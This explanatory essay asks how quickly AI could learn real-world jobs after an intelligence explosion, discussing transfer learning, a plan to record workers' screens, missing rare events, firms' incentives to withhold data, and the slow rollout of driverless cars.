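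AlphaZero used one method for chess, shogi and Go, but it learned each game separately, from millions of simulated games. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that by early 2018 self-taught programs had also done well at no-limit poker and the video game Dota 2, so the approach isn't confined to board games. It still needed games that a computer could play over and over. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a method can transfer, but it provides no evidence that modest data would be enough.

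The Transformer began as a network for language and now also handles images, sound and robot control. These fields are more varied than board games, and robot control is physical. But networks built on the Transformer still have to train on large amounts of data from each new field. The example is also partly chosen with hindsight, since people remember the Transformer because it spread so widely. Knowing how many promising learning methods worked in one field and failed in others would help predict whether the next one will transfer.

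Human learning is the only one of the three that transfers to new domains with modest data. Evolution shaped it for life on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory. But it evolved in creatures that lived in the physical world among other creatures, and was later applied to symbols. AI would have to transfer its skills in the opposite direction, from symbols to the physical world. People who learn string theory also get decades of teaching from textbooks written for human minds.

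Davidson thinks AI companies have a large advantage over evolution because they can aim for transfer and measure it. A company could develop a learning method on mathematics and coding, then test it on *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software and government computer systems. If the method worked there without changes, it would probably work on many physical tasks. Companies could also include a few real tasks in the tests, which partly answers Reed's worry that a data centre lacks a varied set of real problems to learn from.

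The efficient algorithm doesn't yet exist, and Davidson isn't sure that better training from scratch would be enough to produce it. The other candidates are more synthetic data, entirely new paradigms, and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material it is reading without changing its weights. Davidson expects in-context learning to need a richer memory than text, so that a model could store new concepts as it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, note that in-context learning is already sample-efficient, but only for a limited set of tasks, and that there may be no single algorithm that learns efficiently for all tasks.

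The two sides agree on some of the evidence that would help settle the question. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks Narayanan what would count against the view that the outside world limits the speed of AI. Narayanan answers that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would, and so would truly convincing simulations. Cotra adds that outsiders can't easily test for such generalisation because they don't know what a model has already trained on. The companies do know, so they could run the tests.

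### Recording a thousand people

If the algorithm existed, Forethought estimates, collecting the data would not take long. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years of experience

The recordings contain more than eight 40-year careers of experience. If a person takes five years to become an expert, that is 67 times as much experience as one expert needed, so an AI up to 67 times less efficient than a person could still learn the job. Today's systems are much less efficient than that. Self-driving cars, for example, are at least 1,000 times less efficient than people. The plan therefore works only if the explosion has already produced AI that learns far more efficiently. McIntyre similarly told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods.

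Money would not be the main obstacle. The people would keep doing their normal jobs, so a company might pay each of them a bonus of $10,000. That comes to $10 million for each kind of job, or $10 billion for 1,000 kinds. OpenAI planned to spend five times that much on computing power in 2026.

However, the recordings would miss some skills. This gap is easiest to calculate for skills that workers use only in rare events. The table is based on the assumption that an event happens to workers independently and at a constant average rate.

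| How often the event happens to one worker | Expected number in 333 years of recordings | Chance of recording it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 333 | Almost certain |
| Once in 40 years | 8 | Almost certain |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.33 | 28% |
| Once in 10,000 years | 0.03 | 3% |

An emergency that most workers see once in a career would appear about eight times, which might be enough for a good learner. Disasters that most workers never see would usually be absent, though accident reports and simulators could fill part of the gap, as they do for pilots.

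Recording more people does not make it more likely that the data will include events that affect everyone at once. A thousand bankers recorded for the same four months all live through the same period. If a financial crisis begins once every ten years on average, there is about a 3 per cent chance that one will begin during the recordings. Similarly, four months of recordings of a farmer might not include a harvest.

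Other decisions can't be judged until years later. A recording can show how a manager chose a new employee or an investor chose a company, but not whether the choice was right. Old records contain outcomes but rarely the reasoning behind each decision. People face the same difficulty, so an AI could still learn to match a typical expert by imitation. It would have more trouble working out which experts to imitate, or how to do better than all of them.

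Reed describes a related gap in skills that depend on how other people react. Reed likes to plan strategies for *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about 12 hours, but finds them useless within five minutes of play because the other players do unexpected things. Markets are similar, since nobody knows whether customers want a new product until they can buy it. Records of past sales would help with familiar products, but AI might change what people buy and which jobs they do, and earlier records would not show those changes.

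Physical experiments take time. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might need a 60-year trial. Societies also limit experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that the largest barrier to better medicine is a world economy too small to support the necessary infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are slow but ask whether computer testing or different regulation could shorten them. These constraints limit how quickly AI could add to medical knowledge, but they would not prevent it from doing today's medical jobs.

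Davidson's estimate of four months also depends on the first set of recordings being good enough. If Reed is right that it wouldn't be, and a company needed three four-month rounds with two months of analysis after each, the process would take a year and a half. For jobs that only one person does, Davidson expects AI to shadow that person as an apprentice would, which would be slower.

### Would firms share their data?

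Davidson is more worried that firms would refuse to take part. A firm's knowledge of its own work may be its main advantage over competitors. If it gives that knowledge to an AI company, the resulting AI could work for those competitors too. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

A high enough price might change this. An AI that combined many firms' knowledge could produce far more value than any of them earns alone, so the AI company could offer a firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's own shares. But some chief executives would rather run their business than sell it, and others might hold out for a better price. Davidson illustrates holding out with a sandwich industry made up of Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp.

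| Firms that sell their data | Profits of the whole industry | What a firm that refuses earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 a year | $1 |
| Two | $5 a year | $4 |
| All three | $9 a year | – |

When two firms sell, the third controls the only missing data and takes $4 of the $5. The two sellers share at most $1, compared with $2 before, so no pair wants to sell. An agreement among all three is also unstable, because at least one firm will receive $3 or less of the $9 and could get $4 by withdrawing. All three might therefore keep their data, although each could have tripled its profits.

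Davidson doesn't know how realistic this is, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AI company buys from each firm separately. Suppose it instead offers each firm $2 a year on condition that all three accept. A firm that refuses then cancels the deal for everyone and keeps its original $1, so all three do better by accepting, and the AI company keeps $3. Such a contract would be much harder to arrange with 300 firms, because any of them could block it. Competition authorities might also object to one company buying up an industry's knowledge.

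The example also assumes that the firms' data complement one another. If all three were bakeries, an AI could learn to bake from any one of them. No firm would then have scarce data to withhold, and each would have a reason to sell before the others did. Most competitive industries are probably more like the three bakeries, at least for the skills their workers share.

Davidson finds an exclusive deal more convincing. The AI company fine-tunes a model on one firm's data, and the resulting AI works only for that firm. The firm keeps its advantage, but the AI learns more slowly. A firm with ten people in the same job produces only 3.3 years of experience in four months and would need about 33 years to produce 333 years of experience. Those 3.3 years might still be enough if the AI had already learned the common parts of the job elsewhere and needed to learn only the firm's own methods.

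Exclusive deals could also fail because a firm might not trust the AI company to keep its promise, or because the employees who would have to wear the cameras might resist training their own replacements. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention privacy law, especially in health care. Davidson thinks law is a fairly weak barrier, because firms already let cloud providers process sensitive data and the fine-tuning could take place on the firm's own systems. But he expects real delays in heavily regulated industries. In competitive industries, a single firm that adopted AI would put pressure on the rest.

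An AI company could also avoid the firms. Reed suggests the company might build its own factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, at great expense. A commenter on *The Great Data Integration Schlep* suggests that a sufficiently capable AI could learn from published research and use robots to leapfrog existing technology, but expects this to work mostly at small scale.

### How long driverless cars took

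Driving is the best-documented case of AI learning from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loop much like AlphaZero's, in which better technology let cars drive in more realistic conditions, and the better data this produced improved the technology. The loop took over two decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because each round of driving could be only somewhat larger than the last when a car's mistakes can kill people.

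Industry experts badly misjudged how long self-driving cars would take. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes a report that Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had hoped driverless cars would be plentiful enough by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. Urmson later expected their introduction to take another 30 to 50 years. The technology eventually worked, and Kapoor and colleagues now describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers.

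Two decades is still a poor estimate of how long an AI would need after an intelligence explosion. That period began by about 2005, at least seven years before AlexNet, so engineers spent much of it inventing the learning methods. Davidson's plan assumes that those methods already exist and that the new learner needs far less data.

But developers would still have to show that a better learner was safe. Suppose that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need six years, and 10,000 cars would need about seven months. Regulators are unlikely to allow 10,000 cars until the first thousand have done well. Less serious crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner,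 but a system could avoid those and still fail in rare, deadly situations.

This kind of delay depends on how much harm errors do, which Narayanan considers as important as the difficulty of collecting data. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says that AI agents that write research reports have been more useful than those that shop, because a bad report does little harm and a bad purchase wastes money. Bookkeeping errors can usually be reversed, so AI could spread much faster in bookkeeping than in driving or surgery. Errors in AI research also do little harm when experiments are small, since a failed experiment mostly wastes computing power. The slow progress of driverless cars therefore suggests long delays in dangerous work, but it is only weak evidence that the loop inside an AI company will be slow.
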